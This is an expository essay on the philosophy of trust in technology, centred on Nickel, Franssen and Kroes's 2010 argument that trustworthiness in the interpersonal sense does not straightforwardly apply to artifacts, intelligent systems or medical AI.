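# Nickel, Franssen and Kroes on whether technology can be trustworthy

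## The question, and the difference between trust and reliance

In *Can we make sense of the notion of trustworthy technology?* (2010), Nickel, Franssen and Kroes asked whether people can properly trust technical artifacts (objects made intentionally for a function) or can only rely on them. They concluded that the trustworthiness people look for in one another does not carry over straightforwardly to technology. This applies even to intelligent systems that interact with their users and to large socio-technical systems such as civil aviation, which need devices, people and rules to work.

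Nickel, Franssen and Kroes all work in the philosophy of technology, Philip J. Nickel at Eindhoven University of Technology in the Netherlands. Their paper appeared in a special issue of *Knowledge, Technology & Policy* on trust in technology, edited by the philosopher Mariarosaria Taddeo. Her editorial, *Trust in Technology*, linked the problem to the spread of information technology. Once people hand artifacts intellectual work as well as heavy labour, they depend on them more and need criteria for deciding which ones deserve that dependence. They can seldom work this out case by case. Nickel (2011), in *Trust in Technological Systems*, pointed out that even a trained engineer cannot know enough about medicine, transport, food production and other fields to make a calculated choice about most of the technology encountered in an ordinary day.

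### Relying, judging reliable, trusting

A driver has to be at an airport by six in the morning. No bus runs that early, and she goes to bed without booking a taxi. She is relying on her car, because what she does makes sense only if the car starts. Reliance in this sense is a way of acting, and it does not require confidence. The philosopher Richard Holton, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Trust*, held that to rely on something happening, one need only plan on it happening. If the battery has been weak all week and no taxi firm answers the phone, the driver may rely on the car while doubting that it will start.

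Judging the car reliable is different from relying on it. She judges it reliable if she believes it is likely enough to start, compared with her other options, to be worth risking her flight on. A neighbour who never rides in the car may think it just as reliable without relying on it.

Engineers have a narrower notion. In the textbook definition that Nickel quotes, reliability is the probability that an item will perform its required function, without failing, for a stated time and under stated conditions. Leave out the time or the conditions and there is no figure to give. As an illustration, suppose that some part of the car fails at a constant rate of 0.0001 per hour of running, or once in 10,000 hours on average. A constant rate means that the chance of survival shrinks by the same proportion in every hour, so the probability of running for t hours without failure is e^(−0.0001t). For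 1,000 hours this comes to e^(−0.1), about 90%. For a two-hour drive it comes to 99.98%. (Real parts wear out, and their failure rates climb with age, so the constant rate is a simplification.)

The driver cannot decide what to do from a figure like this alone. Ninety percent over 1,000 hours might be fine for a reading lamp and alarming for a brake. She combines an estimate of this kind, usually a rough one from memory of past mornings, with how bad it would be to miss a flight and what else she could arrange.

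Does she also trust the car? If trust is more than the judgment she has already made, it must be a further attitude, and much of the philosophy of trust is about what that attitude contains. Philosophers often contrast trust with "mere reliance", and most of them, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, treat trust as reliance with some extra factor. Nickel objected to this contrast because relying is a way of acting, while trusting is an attitude. Trust is better compared with another attitude, the judgment that something is reliable. The distinction matters because people clearly rely on machines, but that alone doesn't show whether they trust them.

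### Betrayal and disappointment

The usual way to test for the further attitude is to consider what happens when things go wrong. Suppose the driver had asked her brother for a lift and he had promised to come, but at five in the morning he decided to sleep instead. She misses her flight, as she would have with a dead battery, but she now has a complaint against him that she could not have had against the car. He has betrayed her trust, or at least let her down, whereas a car that failed to start would only have disappointed her.

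The test goes back to the philosopher Annette Baier, who wrote in 1986 that trust can be betrayed and not just disappointed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates her point with an alarm clock: its owner may be disappointed when it breaks, but the clock has not betrayed anyone. Katherine Hawley later used the example of a shelf that gives way under a vase, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics and Epistemology of Trust* reports. The test concerns the feeling that would be fitting, which may differ from what someone actually feels when, for example, they shout at a car. *Demoralising Trust*, a paper on how far trust depends on moral expectations, allows that a range of responses fit a car that won't start, but does not include betrayal among them.

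A person can be in the position of the alarm clock, as something that others predict and use, so the test does not simply divide people from things. In an example of Baier's, Immanuel Kant's neighbours set their clocks by his daily walk. They relied on him, with good reason, but he would not have betrayed them by staying in bed one morning. In Hawley's example, a colleague habitually brings too much lunch to work and lets someone else eat the leftovers. That person may come to count on the leftovers, but has no grievance on the day the colleague brings the right amount. Hawley thought a grievance would start to make sense if the two had planned to eat together. The test picks out a particular relation, and the claim about machines is that nobody can stand in that relation to one.

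The betrayal test deals better than other accounts with the case of a confidence trickster, who counts on the kindness of the person he is cheating. If trust were simply reliance on someone's goodwill, the trickster would be trusting his victim, which seems wrong. Under the betrayal test he isn't, because he would have no grounds for feeling betrayed if the victim saw through him.

The test has weak points too. Parents sometimes lend the family car to a teenager they half expect to misuse it, hoping that the gesture will make the child more responsible. Philosophers call this therapeutic trust, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists it as a likely exception because the parents will probably feel disappointed rather than betrayed if the teenager misuses the car. *Demoralising Trust* adds that trust can fail without anyone having done wrong, and that this can hurt as much as betrayal.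 It also notes that Holton put less emphasis on betrayal in his later work with Jacopo Domenicucci.

These cases cast doubt on the claim that there is trust only where feeling betrayed would be fitting, though not on the converse, that such a feeling is fitting only where there was trust. This matters for machines because the step from "a car cannot betray its driver" to "a driver cannot trust her car" depends on the first claim. But each case involves a person who could have betrayed somebody in other circumstances, so none of them shows that anyone can trust a thing that could never betray anybody.

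### Holton and Jones on machines

By the time of the 2010 paper, machines were a standard example of something to which trust does not apply. Holton used them this way in 1994, in an article on whether a person can decide to trust. When people trust and are let down, he wrote, they feel more than the disappointment a machine would cause: "We feel betrayed." Here he assumed without argument that readers would agree about machines, and used that agreement to show what is special about people.

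In 1996, Karen Jones argued that a person can rely on machinery but cannot trust it. She understood trust as optimism about another's goodwill and competence, and machinery cannot have goodwill because it has no will. In the passage that Nickel quotes, she counts on her computer not to destroy her documents and on an old car to get her about, but the car "is reliable rather than trustworthy".

Jones's wording is less strict than this suggests. In the longer passage given by the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, she asks for a generous reading of "will" that includes firms and government bodies, and concludes that "only agents, natural or artificial, can be trusted". So "artificial" most likely refers to organisations. Still, the principle excludes machines because they lack wills, not because people built them. Excluding a machine that had something like a will would require a separate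 argument, which may be why Nickel, Franssen and Kroes focused on intelligent systems and not on cars.

Jones later gave up the goodwill account. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, she came to think that a definition of goodwill broad enough to cover all cases of trust would make the word "a meaningless catchall". Her verdict on the old car probably still holds, because most rival accounts imply it too. Nickel (2017), in *Being Pragmatic about Trust*, listed what various philosophers have required of a trusting person. Some ask for optimism about the other's goodwill or moral integrity, and others for an expectation that the other will respond to the fact that one is depending on them. A car has no goodwill or integrity, and it does not respond to the fact that someone depends on it. Hawley's account also excludes the car, because it holds that trust involves believing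 that the other has a commitment and relying on them to meet it, and a car has no commitments.

Normative expectation is a less clear case than the other items on the list. Some philosophers hold that trust involves this kind of expectation, which is the view that someone ought to perform, as opposed to the prediction that they will. People ordinarily think that a car with a new battery ought to start. It is unclear whether this "ought" is anything like the one that applied to the brother, but a defender of trust in artifacts can make a better case from normative expectation than from goodwill or commitment.

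If Holton and Jones are right, calling a device trustworthy is, taken literally, a mistake about what kind of thing a device is. To be trustworthy is to deserve trust, and something nobody can trust can neither deserve trust nor fail to deserve it. A car that has started every morning for ten years would then be more reliable than one that has never started, but no more trustworthy. Someone who advertises trustworthy technology might mean that the product is reliable, in which case "reliable" is the better term, since engineers state reliability as a number under specified test conditions. Or the advertiser might mean that the makers deserve trust, which is a claim about people. On this view, as Nickel describes it, talk of trusting technology is "just a relaxed manner of speaking".

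Nickel and colleagues allowed that some notion of trustworthiness might apply to technology, but held that it would have to differ significantly from the one people apply to each other. They also recognised that the answer depends on what trust is. On a rational-choice account, trusting someone is just judging that the risk of relying on them is worth taking, so the driver already trusts her car, and "trustworthy" adds nothing to "reliable". The interesting dispute arises only on accounts where trust requires more, such as a motive like goodwill in the trusted party.

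### Two other answers from the same issue

In *Trusting our selves to technology*, which comes just before this paper in the special issue, Asle Kiran and Peter-Paul Verbeek (2010) thought that the usual debate starts from a bad picture, in which humans and technologies are separate things, each complete in itself, that then affect each other. People who accept this picture tend either to rely on technology as an extension of human powers or to view it with suspicion as a source of risk. Kiran and Verbeek held instead that technologies help to make people the kind of subjects they are. To use a technology is then to trust oneself to it, and this trust takes the form of confidence, a deliberate handing over of oneself. They denied that this means uncritical submission, because people who recognise how technology shapes them can take an active part in the shaping.

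On this approach, the airport run matters much less than the fact that the driver has arranged her life partly around her car. Because she has it, she lives where no bus runs before six and took a job that involves early flights. She can do this more or less knowingly. The idea has a precedent in Baier, who wrote of trusting somebody *with* something one values; here the valued thing is oneself. It contradicts the 2010 paper less directly than it may seem to, because Kiran and Verbeek were describing what a user does in taking up a technology, while Nickel, Franssen and Kroes were asking whether the technology can deserve trust. The driver could entrust herself to her car in Kiran and Verbeek's sense and still have no grounds for feeling betrayed when it failed.

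Joseph Pitt (2010), in *It's not about technology*, argued that "Can we trust technology?" has no answer. He held that the question is open-ended because there is no such thing as technology in general, and that only specific questions can have specific answers. He thought the underlying issue is whether to trust people, and that even this question has to name a person and a task. S. D. Noam Cook wrote a comment on the paper for the same issue. Cook (2010), in *M. Ng, The technological trustworthy*, agreed with Pitt that trusting technology is really a matter of trusting people, but disagreed with him about the nature of trust.

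Pitt's demand for specific questions is easy to accept, and Nickel, Franssen and Kroes largely met it by examining particular kinds of system. But making a question about technology specific does not by itself make it a question about people. "Will this car start at five tomorrow morning?" is a very specific question about a car. To make it a question about the engineers who designed the ignition, or the mechanic who last checked the battery, Pitt needs the separate claim that trust in a device is always trust in somebody.

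## The 2010 argument, step by step

Nickel and colleagues sorted existing accounts of trust by whether it matters why the trusted party performs. On what they called pure rational-choice accounts, reliability is enough, whatever the trusted party's motive. On "motivation-attributing" accounts, anyone who trusts ascribes a particular kind of motive to the trusted party, and only a party that has that motive is trustworthy.

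Taddeo's editorial presents the division slightly differently, as one between occurrences of trust. On that reading, both kinds could coexist, and the driver might trust her car in one way and her brother in the other. The difference matters little for the question about technology, because on either reading only the kind that involves motives goes beyond reliability.

### Trust as a risk worth taking

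The philosopher Melvin Chen (2021), in *Trust and Trust-Engineering in Artificial Intelligence Research*, gives a compact version of the rational-choice view. For Chen, trust relates four things: a person A who trusts, a party B whom A trusts, an action that A wants from B, and the goal that the action serves. A assigns a probability m to B's performing the action, and trusts B if m is at least a threshold n. Chen takes the threshold from Diego Gambetta's work on trust, and calls the version in which B is an AI system a "modified pure rational-choice account", borrowing a label from the 2010 paper.

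Chen leaves the value of n open. One way to set it is to use the sociologist James Coleman's view of trust. Nickel reports that Coleman understood trust as a disposition to rely on someone when the expected gains justify the losses. If success brings a gain of g, failure brings a loss of c, and not relying changes nothing, then relying breaks even when m × g = (1 − m) × c. Setting n to the value of m at that point gives n = c/(g + c).

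Suppose a hiker in fog could cut across a moor instead of following the road. Good directions would save her one hour, and bad ones would delay her by nineteen, most of them spent waiting for daylight. The threshold is therefore 19/20, or 95%. If a navigation program finds the right path on 97% of such crossings, relying on it saves her 0.97 hours and loses her 0.57 on average, a net gain of 0.4 hours, so on this account she trusts the program. At 93% she would lose 0.4 hours on average and would not trust it. The same calculation applies to a local guide who offers to lead her across, so she would trust the guide at 97% but not at 93%.

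The guide's character still matters, because the hiker may raise her estimate of m if she hears that he is conscientious. But his conscientiousness is then only evidence about performance, like a good review of the program's maps. Once she has settled on a value for m, his motives make no further difference.

An account like this is very permissive about what counts as trusting a person. Nickel illustrates this with a Trust Game, an exercise economists use to study cooperation. Francesca can give George $20, which he will turn into $80, and George alone decides whether she gets any of it back. She hands over the money because she thinks he regards her as an enemy and likes to keep his enemies close. On Coleman's view she trusts him, but most philosophers would say she is only making a shrewd guess.

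The formula is also permissive about things. A gambler who stakes $1 on heads to win $3 needs a probability of only 1/4, and a fair coin offers 1/2, so by the formula the gambler trusts the coin to land heads. That sounds wrong. Nickel reports Kroes's observation that someone who has bet on heads has no grounds to be angry with the coin for landing tails, which helps explain why a favourable bet does not seem to be enough for trust.

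### Trust as a view of someone's motives

Motivation-attributing accounts add a condition about the trusted party's motives. In her Tanner Lectures on trust, Baier says that trusting someone involves a belief, usually unspoken, in their goodwill and competence. She adds that trust has a distinctive feel, which people notice most when it is missing, for instance when they move from a friendly neighbourhood to a tense one. Jones, whose theory Chen treats as the model for these accounts, requires more specifically that the person who trusts expect the other to be "directly and favourably moved" by the thought that someone is counting on them.

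Competence and goodwill can fail separately. As Nickel notes, people link accidental failures with incompetence and deliberate ones with ill will, and children learn to tell the two apart in their second or third year. A guide can lose the path by misreading the ground, or can abandon the hiker because a better-paying customer turns up. A navigation program can fail in the first way, but it is hard to see what would count as its failing in the second. Motivation-attributing accounts of trustworthiness require goodwill as well as competence.

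The political scientist Russell Hardin is harder to classify. In *Trust and Trustworthiness* (2002), he described trust as "encapsulated interest". I trust you because I think you want our relationship to continue, which gives you a reason of your own to take my interests seriously. The guide who hopes to be hired again next summer fits this description even if he dislikes the hiker. Hardin reasons about incentives much as Coleman does, and his definition doesn't require goodwill. But it does specify a motive, and Nickel points out that Hardin and his co-workers restricted trust to relationships in which one person has specific beliefs about the other's motive. So by the wording of the 2010 distinction, encapsulated interest belongs with the motivation-attributing accounts. The word "pure" in the other family's name also suggests that an account can draw on rational choice and still require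 a motive.

### The dilemma

In reconstruction, the argument has four premises and a conclusion:

1. An account of trust either leaves open why the trusted party performs or requires a particular kind of motive.
2. If it leaves this open, calling a technology trustworthy says no more than that it is reliable enough to be worth the risk.
3. If it requires a motive, a technology is trustworthy only if it has that motive.
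4. Even the technologies that look most like objects of trust do not straightforwardly have such motives.
5. So "trustworthy technology" either adds nothing to "reliable technology" or does not straightforwardly apply.

Someone who agrees with Coleman can accept all this. On that view, trust in people is only a judgment that the risk is worth taking, so technology lacks nothing that trust in people requires. Nickel later gave a serious argument for this view, using the French explorer La Salle's arrival at an Illinois settlement. The two parties met with weapons drawn, showed each other peace pipes and were soon eating together, though neither had much reason to believe in the other's goodwill. Nickel argued that if trust is supposed to explain how cooperation starts, a definition that excludes such meetings leaves out cases that matter.

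He also observed that the contrast between reliability and trustworthiness is sharper in some languages than in others. In Dutch, *betrouwbaarheid* can translate both words, and French *fiable* similarly covers both meanings. This makes it risky to rest the case on what the English word "trust" seems to mean. It doesn't refute the distinction, since Dutch speakers can still distinguish a person breaking a promise from a battery going flat.

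### Systems that interact with their users

The argument depends mostly on the fourth premise, which Nickel, Franssen and Kroes tested on two kinds of technology that at first seem most suited to trust. One was intelligent systems that interact with users. Chen cites their paper for a growing tendency to describe such systems in terms once used only for people, such as autonomy, agency and choice. People do this even with simple machines. Chen mentions research in which owners of robot vacuum cleaners called them "crazy" or "sick".

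The temptation is greater when a system gives advice. In *Trust, Discourse Ethics, and Persuasive Technology*, Nickel and Spahn considered devices designed to influence what their users do. Trusting these devices seemed to them to go further than trusting other technology and to call for a richer normative attitude, perhaps even one that treats the device as a person.

A program that reminds a patient to take her pills might ask how she slept, detect when she skips a dose and change the wording of its messages until she responds. It seems to meet Jones's condition because what it does depends on what the patient needs. But Jones also requires the other party to be moved by the thought that someone is counting on them, and a program can adjust its messages by rule without any such thought. If the patient still ascribes concern to the program, she has something like the attitude of trust. Her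 attitude does not make the program trustworthy, because trustworthiness requires the program to have the motive.

Hardin's account looks more promising for a machine, because self-interest is less demanding than goodwill. A company could design the program to keep the patient using it for as long as possible, and the program would then behave much like a guide who wants repeat business. But the guide values the relationship with the customer, whereas it is more natural to say that the company, rather than the program, values the relationship with the patient.

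These considerations depend on what the system is like. The interactive systems of 2010 could not hold an open-ended conversation. A system with something closer to motives of its own would need to be examined again, and the word "straightforwardly" allows for that.

### Systems made up of people, devices and rules

The other test case was complex socio-technical systems. The objection that machines have no wills is much weaker here, because these systems contain people. Civil aviation, for example, includes pilots, mechanics and controllers, many of whom care about the safety of passengers they will never meet, so the system contains the goodwill that trustworthiness may require.

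It is difficult to infer a motive of the whole from the motives of these people. A mechanic may be conscientious and a controller may want to keep her job, but it doesn't follow that aviation itself is conscientious or wants anything. The passenger also usually doesn't know who these people are.

Organisations also try to make their performance independent of any one person's motives. Nickel gives the example of an institution where a client can appeal to a supervisor if an employee neglects her case. The client relies on a person, but she bases her expectations on how the institution works, and Nickel classed this attitude as confidence instead of trust. Similarly, a second pilot and a system of inspections allow an airline passenger to fly without forming a view about anyone's goodwill, and she has less need to form one the better these arrangements work.

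Such systems still involve trust in people. *Trust and technology*, a paper on aviation regulation, describes how the US Federal Aviation Administration evaluates new aircraft designs. The agency delegates much of the technical work to manufacturers, whose staff have practical knowledge that regulators lack, and regulates at a distance by judging whom to trust. An official may well form a view of an engineer's motives, but this is trust between people within the system, and it doesn't give the passenger a motive to ascribe to the system as a whole.

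Large systems also raise a problem for the rational-choice account, because people often cannot avoid them. Nickel discusses an electronic voting system in the United Arab Emirates, where the rulers' courts appointed the few thousand citizens who could vote. A paper on the system took the fact that nobody requested a recount and no fraud was recorded as perhaps the clearest sign of voters' trust. Nickel objects that people can go along with a system they can hardly avoid while tolerating it grudgingly and feeling strongly that it is risky.

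This distinction is a problem for the threshold formula. Suppose the hiker's road floods, and her only alternative to crossing the moor is to wait nine hours for the water to fall. Relying on the guide is now worthwhile if 20m − 19 is at least −9, so the threshold drops from 95% to 50%. A guide who is right 60% of the time was below the threshold before the flood and is above it afterwards, though he knows the moor no better. It now makes sense for the hiker to follow him, but it would be odd to say the flood made him trustworthy.

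### How strong the conclusion is

Nickel and colleagues concluded only that the motivation-attributing concept "cannot be straightforwardly applied" to the two kinds of system. They did not claim that trustworthy technology is impossible, and their conclusion still allows for a notion that departs significantly from the "full-blown" one. The concept presumably applies no better to simpler artifacts, since attributing a motive to a car is less plausible than attributing one to an interactive program. In 2011, Nickel placed the burden of proof on anyone who thinks people can trust artifacts in an interesting sense that goes beyond reliability.

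A notion of trust can differ from trust between people and still be acceptable. Philosophers also write about trust in governments and in oneself, and according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, most would agree that such forms are coherent only if they share important features with trust between people. A usable notion of trustworthy technology therefore has to resemble interpersonal trust enough to count as trust, while still applying to things without goodwill.

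Normative expectation may offer such a notion, and if so, the second premise of the dilemma is false. In a 2011 article on computer systems in health care, Nickel defined trust partly by the expectation that a person or thing should perform in a particular way. A person or thing is then trustworthy if it is likely to perform and to meet that expectation. This is a third kind of account. Like Coleman's, it requires no particular motive, but it requires more than a probability. Hawley's account of trust between people is similar, since it requires a commitment but no particular motive for keeping it.

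Some versions of normative expectation are hard to apply to technology. Chen follows the philosopher Margaret Urban Walker in distinguishing between expecting that someone will do something and expecting it *of* them. On Chen's reading, expecting it of them makes them responsible for doing it, and a pill-reminder program seems no more able to bear responsibility than to feel goodwill. Nickel's version requires less, so it fits artifacts more easily. It is also consistent with the 2010 conclusion, because trustworthiness that requires neither motive nor responsibility differs significantly from the interpersonal kind.

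Two of the three co-authors seem to disagree about whether such an expectation exists. In 2009 Franssen considered what it means to say that a car ought to start. As Nickel reads him, it is either a prediction that the car will start or a claim on the manufacturer or dealer to keep their side of a deal. Nickel rejected that choice and argued that people can feel entitled to a performance from the car itself. If Franssen is right, this supposed third option amounts to either reliability or an expectation of people.

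## Whether trust in a device is trust in the people behind it

Trust in a device might always be just an expectation of people. The philosopher Gloria Origgi took this view of bridges in 2008. As Nickel reports it, a person who trusts a bridge not to crumble underfoot really trusts the people who built it and the officials responsible for its upkeep. Pitt needed a claim of this kind. It would also make the 2010 conclusion easier to accept, because builders and officials have motives and can deserve trust in the full interpersonal sense, even if a bridge cannot.

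### The argument from the ignition

Nickel rejected the proposal in *Trust in Technological Systems*, which he drafted in 2011 and published in 2013. His own example is a Honda that he trusts to start. Applied to the driver with the early flight, the argument has these steps:

1. Someone can trust a thing for a particular performance only if they, or a person they care about, could rely on it for that performance.
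2. When the driver turns the key, she relies on the ignition firing.
3. The car makes the ignition fire. Honda's employees don't, although they built a car that does.
4. So she does not rely on the employees for the firing, and cannot be trusting them for it.
5. What she trusts to fire the ignition must therefore be the car.

An obvious reply is that she also relies on Honda to have built a car that starts. The first premise allows this, since the employees built the car and she is counting on them to have done it well. Origgi could say that this was always the trust in question.

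The reply is right that the driver can trust Honda, but it replaces her trust that the car will start tomorrow with trust that Honda built it well. Either can turn out true without the other. If the engineers did excellent work and hers is the one ignition coil in ten thousand that fails early, Honda has not let her down, yet something she was counting on has failed. If the inspectors skipped her car, it might still start every morning for twenty years.

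Nickel's argument also has a gap. His first premise, a condition that trust must meet, rules out the employees as the ones she trusts to fire the ignition, but it doesn't show that she trusts anything to fire it. She might rely on the car, judge it reliable, and trust only Honda. To reach the last step, Nickel needs a separate reason for counting her attitude to the car as trust.

### Being entitled to a performance

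His reason is what he calls the Entitlement Account. On this account, to trust something is to be willing to rely on its performance for something one values, while holding that the performance is worth relying on, which is a judgment of reliability, and that one is entitled to rely on it, which is a normative expectation. People usually express this expectation by saying that the thing is "supposed to" do something.

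Nickel's notion of entitlement shares something with each of two ways philosophers already use the word, but it differs from both. In the first, a person is entitled to a belief, such as that physical objects exist, if they may hold it without being open to criticism even though no argument conclusively supports it. In the second, an entitlement is a right against somebody: if a person wins three apples in a bet, the loser has a duty to hand them over. Like the first kind, Nickel's entitlement is a default. People may rely on devices until they have a specific reason for doubt, because nobody could live normally in a technological society while demanding proof that each device works. Like the second kind, it concerns what ought to happen, but this "ought" comes in the first instance from the artifact's function and need not correspond to anyone's duty.

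In one of his cases, a writer works on a manuscript all day, clicks "save" and plans to open the document the next morning. If the latest version isn't there, the writer will think that the program was supposed to save it. Neither of Franssen's two readings, a prediction or a claim on the supplier, fits this thought very well. If the program loses one document in a hundred thousand, the prediction may have been good, and the writer may have no reason to revise it. If volunteers wrote the program and gave it away with a notice disclaiming all liability, the writer has no deal to hold anyone to, but the program was still supposed to save the document.

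Someone who sides with Franssen could answer that "supposed to" merely classifies the program as defective. A person can judge a neighbour's car defective without ever riding in it, and nobody would call that trust. Nickel's account adds that the person is disposed to rely on the thing and feels entitled to do so. It is hard to say whether the result is a new attitude or just a combination of two familiar ones.

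Nickel does have a good example of the difference that function makes. When a vending machine rejects a coin, he says, the customer feels a sense of entitlement that the gambler who bet on heads did not. The size of the risk doesn't explain the contrast, since the gambler may have staked exactly what the drink costs. The explanation is that coins are made for buying things, not for landing heads.

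### Anger at machines

Much of the evidence that people have this attitude comes from how they behave when machines fail. People can get angry when a car won't start or a computer won't print the last chapter of a dissertation. Nickel argues that merely having predicted the machine would work gives them no reason for anger. A likely event can fail to happen even if the estimate of its likelihood was right, and the fitting response to the surprise would be curiosity or puzzlement rather than anger.

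However, anger may have a simpler source. The psychological survey that Nickel cites connects it with infants' attempts to master their physical surroundings, and an infant straining to reach a toy presumably has no view about what the toy ought to do. Adults also swear at rain and tree roots. People can get frustrated just because a goal is blocked, so their anger at machines is weak evidence that they trust them. The coin example is better evidence, because the gambler and the thirsty customer may be equally frustrated, but only the customer's irritation seems to make sense.

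Nickel asks only that the attitude exist and be intelligible, and does not try to show that it is ultimately justified. He compares the attitude with blame. Philosophers who deny free will think that blame is never legitimate, but they don't conclude that nobody blames anyone.

Even so, it might be wrong to call this attitude trust. Viehoff (2023), in *Making Trust Safe for AI?*, lists four requirements that philosophers widely place on an account of trust, including that it account for feelings of betrayal. The Entitlement Account does not do this for cars, and Nickel doesn't want it to. He gives the example of a baker who prepares dough on Tuesday evening and relies on her own memory and skill to finish the job on Wednesday. If she forgets, she will be annoyed with herself, but she will have nobody to accuse of betrayal. Nickel still regards this as a failure of trust.

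The dispute about cars therefore depends partly on how one interprets the baker example. Accepting that people trust their own memories gives one a reason to stop requiring that trust be open to betrayal, and one can then accept that people trust cars too. Anger doesn't settle the dispute, because someone who denies that people trust their memories will see both cases as reliance followed by irritation.

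### Makers and certifiers as reasons for trust

Although Nickel denies that the driver trusts the makers, he thinks that whether her trust is reasonable depends largely on them. Most users cannot weigh failure probabilities well, but he describes two kinds of evidence that they can understand without statistics. One is that a failure would harm the maker, for example through a fine, a damaged reputation or lost business. The other is that independent parties who share the user's values have staked their own reputations on the product. Both help to show that the maker has an interest in serving the user's interests, much as in Hardin's account of trust as encapsulated interest. A certificate from a government authority that can punish failures is an example of such evidence.

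Nickel imagines someone who joins a social networking site because her friends use it without trouble. One friend then finds her own private details publicly visible and blames the software, though she made the mistake herself. If the newcomer trusted the site only because of her friends' experience, her trust may vanish. If she also knew that an independent body checks the site's privacy standards, she might hesitate before she stopped trusting it. He concludes that designers should give users sound reasons for trust. It isn't enough to build a good product and then persuade people to use it by whatever means work.

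### From engineers to firms and regulators

Nickel gave the makers a more prominent place in the 2021 chapter *Trust in engineering*, describing trust as running from the user to the technology and through it to the engineer. The relation is indirect because engineers, unlike doctors or lawyers, rarely meet the people who depend on them. Someone with a heart monitor presumes that whoever designed it took suitable care.

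People notice engineers when something collapses. In 1907 the unfinished Quebec Bridge fell, killing dozens of workers. Its consulting engineer, Theodore Cooper, had extended cantilever construction beyond its earlier uses without enough testing, and he was out of touch with the people on site, who could see growing signs of strain. According to an account that Nickel quotes, the disaster seriously damaged public confidence in the whole engineering profession. After a second disaster at the same place, Canadian engineers adopted a ceremony, still in use, in which new members pledge to be aware of their responsibility to society and receive a ring as a reminder.

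After recent failures, people have come to distrust companies and government oversight bodies, instead of engineers or in addition to them. This happened to Volkswagen in the Dieselgate scandal of 2015, when it admitted fitting cars with software that cheated emissions tests, and to the motorway company Autostrade after a bridge collapsed in Genoa in 2018. Nickel attributes this change partly to a shift in who is responsible for technological risk. Governments took on more of this responsibility during the twentieth century, as the sociologist Ulrich Beck argued, and in recent decades they have handed part of the checking to companies themselves and to accountancy firms. Responsibility that once lay with an engineer is now spread across many people and institutions.

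Nickel treats blame after an accident as a clue to whom people trusted before it. This inference is risky because many drivers who blamed Autostrade had probably never wondered who maintained the bridge. An inquiry can lead people to blame someone they had never heard of.

Dieselgate also separates trust in a maker from trust in a device more sharply than the ignition example does, because the cars still started every morning while their owners had a serious complaint against Volkswagen. The case is awkward for Nickel's two kinds of evidence, too. Regulators had certified the cars and could punish the company, as they later did, so buyers had just the kind of reasons he recommends, and those reasons misled them.

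In his work on automation, Nickel repeated his earlier objection that users do not rely on engineers for the particular things a system does. He added that the idea of indirect trust in the people behind a device applies equally well to buses and bannisters, so it can't explain what is special about automation. Yet he kept the engineer's indirect role as one of three factors that together support talk of trust in complex automated systems. The others are the human-like cues that designers add to invite trust, and the system's capacity to represent its surroundings and draw inferences, which people can assess as correct or incorrect. He had become more doubtful about trust in simple artifacts. He wrote that when someone drives over a bridge, trust arguably explains nothing beyond what reliance explains, though he referred readers to his 2013 chapter for the opposing view.

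### Discretionary authority in medicine

In *Trust in medical artificial intelligence*, Nickel (2022) replied to critics such as Ryan and Hatherley, who hold that people can rely on medical AI but cannot trust it. On his account, a clinician trusts an application when she is disposed to give it discretionary authority over questions that matter in practice, because she expects it to perform well and thinks it ought to. Discretionary authority is authority to settle a question within limits, where no rule fixes the answer beforehand. He took the idea from the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart.

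The word "because" excludes cases where someone hands over a decision only for lack of a better option, which Nickel does not count as trust. The hiker who follows a mediocre guide across the moor after her road floods therefore doesn't trust him, though she did under the threshold formula.

His main example is a hospital that adopts a colour-coded risk score. A clinician used to decide whether a fragile patient should have an intervention by combining a few data with her own observations. Now she relies largely on the score, which an algorithm calculates from the patient's chart and biomarkers. Suppose, to fill in the case, that the score estimates the risk of readmission within 30 days and that green means a risk below 5%. She sends a patient with a green score home without arranging a follow-up visit, and he is back within a week.

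This may be nobody's fault, since a few green patients will return even if the score is sound. But suppose the developers tested the score only on patients much younger than hers, and the true return rate among her green patients is 15%. She would expect fewer than 10 out of 200 to return, but about 30 do. The application has failed to serve its purpose, and she has grounds for complaint.

She can't sensibly address it to the application, which in Nickel's phrase is "the object, but not the bearer" of a moral obligation. Similarly, the obligation to keep a lift safe falls on the building's owner. In the hospital, the obligation falls on the AI practitioners, Nickel's term for the professionals who put AI to practical use, including those who design and deploy it. They owe it to the clinician because they invited her to transfer some of her authority, and they also owe the patient due care.

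The clinician in this example has handed over only the question of readmission. If managers secretly use the same application to compare staff performance, and she would not endorse this, her trust is unsound even if every score is accurate. She can also hand over too much herself by sticking to a green score when her patient looks ill. Nickel therefore asks which question an application settles, whether there are good reasons to let it do so, whether the clinician has access to those reasons, and whether the application's authority stays within its proper scope.

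On the account so far, the clinician trusts the application itself. For anyone who finds that unacceptable, Nickel sketched a reductive option on which the practitioners exercise the discretionary authority through the application. He saw two difficulties with this option. The clinician has probably never met the practitioners and could not name them. She also relies on the application's outputs rather than the practitioners' own, and the application can be bad even if the practitioners are good.

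He answered the first difficulty with the example of a person in quarantine who comes to trust whoever delivers parcels to the building, without knowing whether it is one courier or several. In answer to the second, he proposed that the clinician has attitudes to both the application and the practitioners. Her expectations are directly about the application, and she trusts the practitioners *through* it, much as a listener forms a judgment of an unknown composer through a piece of music.

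The parcel example does show that trust can be anonymous, but the courier brings the parcel personally, so the example doesn't help with the second difficulty. The composer analogy, which Nickel himself called imperfect, fits the hospital case less well than it seems to, because a composer chose the notes that the audience hears, whereas no practitioner decided that this particular patient should be green.

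### How the 2013 and 2022 positions differ

In 2013 Nickel held that trust in people cannot fully explain trust in an artifact. In 2022 he left open whether it can, and described a way it might. He also changed how he connected expectation and obligation. In the earlier account, the entitlement was not a right against anybody, though it could help justify one. In the later account, practitioners who invite a clinician's trust owe her something as a result, which is close to the claim on the maker that Franssen had in mind.

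One can hold both positions, depending on what the reduction is meant to achieve. The ignition argument still rules out the claim that the clinician trusts the practitioners to produce this patient's score, because no practitioner produces it. But Nickel wanted only to translate the moral content of statements about trust in AI into statements about people and institutions, and he kept the application as something the clinician has expectations of. On Viehoff's reading of the 2022 account, the user expects the system to serve its function but blames the designer if it doesn't. Similarly, a driver can think that her car ought to start and complain to the dealer when it doesn't.

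The ignition example then supports a weaker conclusion, that trusting the maker is not trusting the maker *to start the car*. The clinician can still trust the practitioners to have supplied a sound application, just as the driver can trust Honda to have built a sound car. The 2013 argument never ruled that out.

### The network around a system

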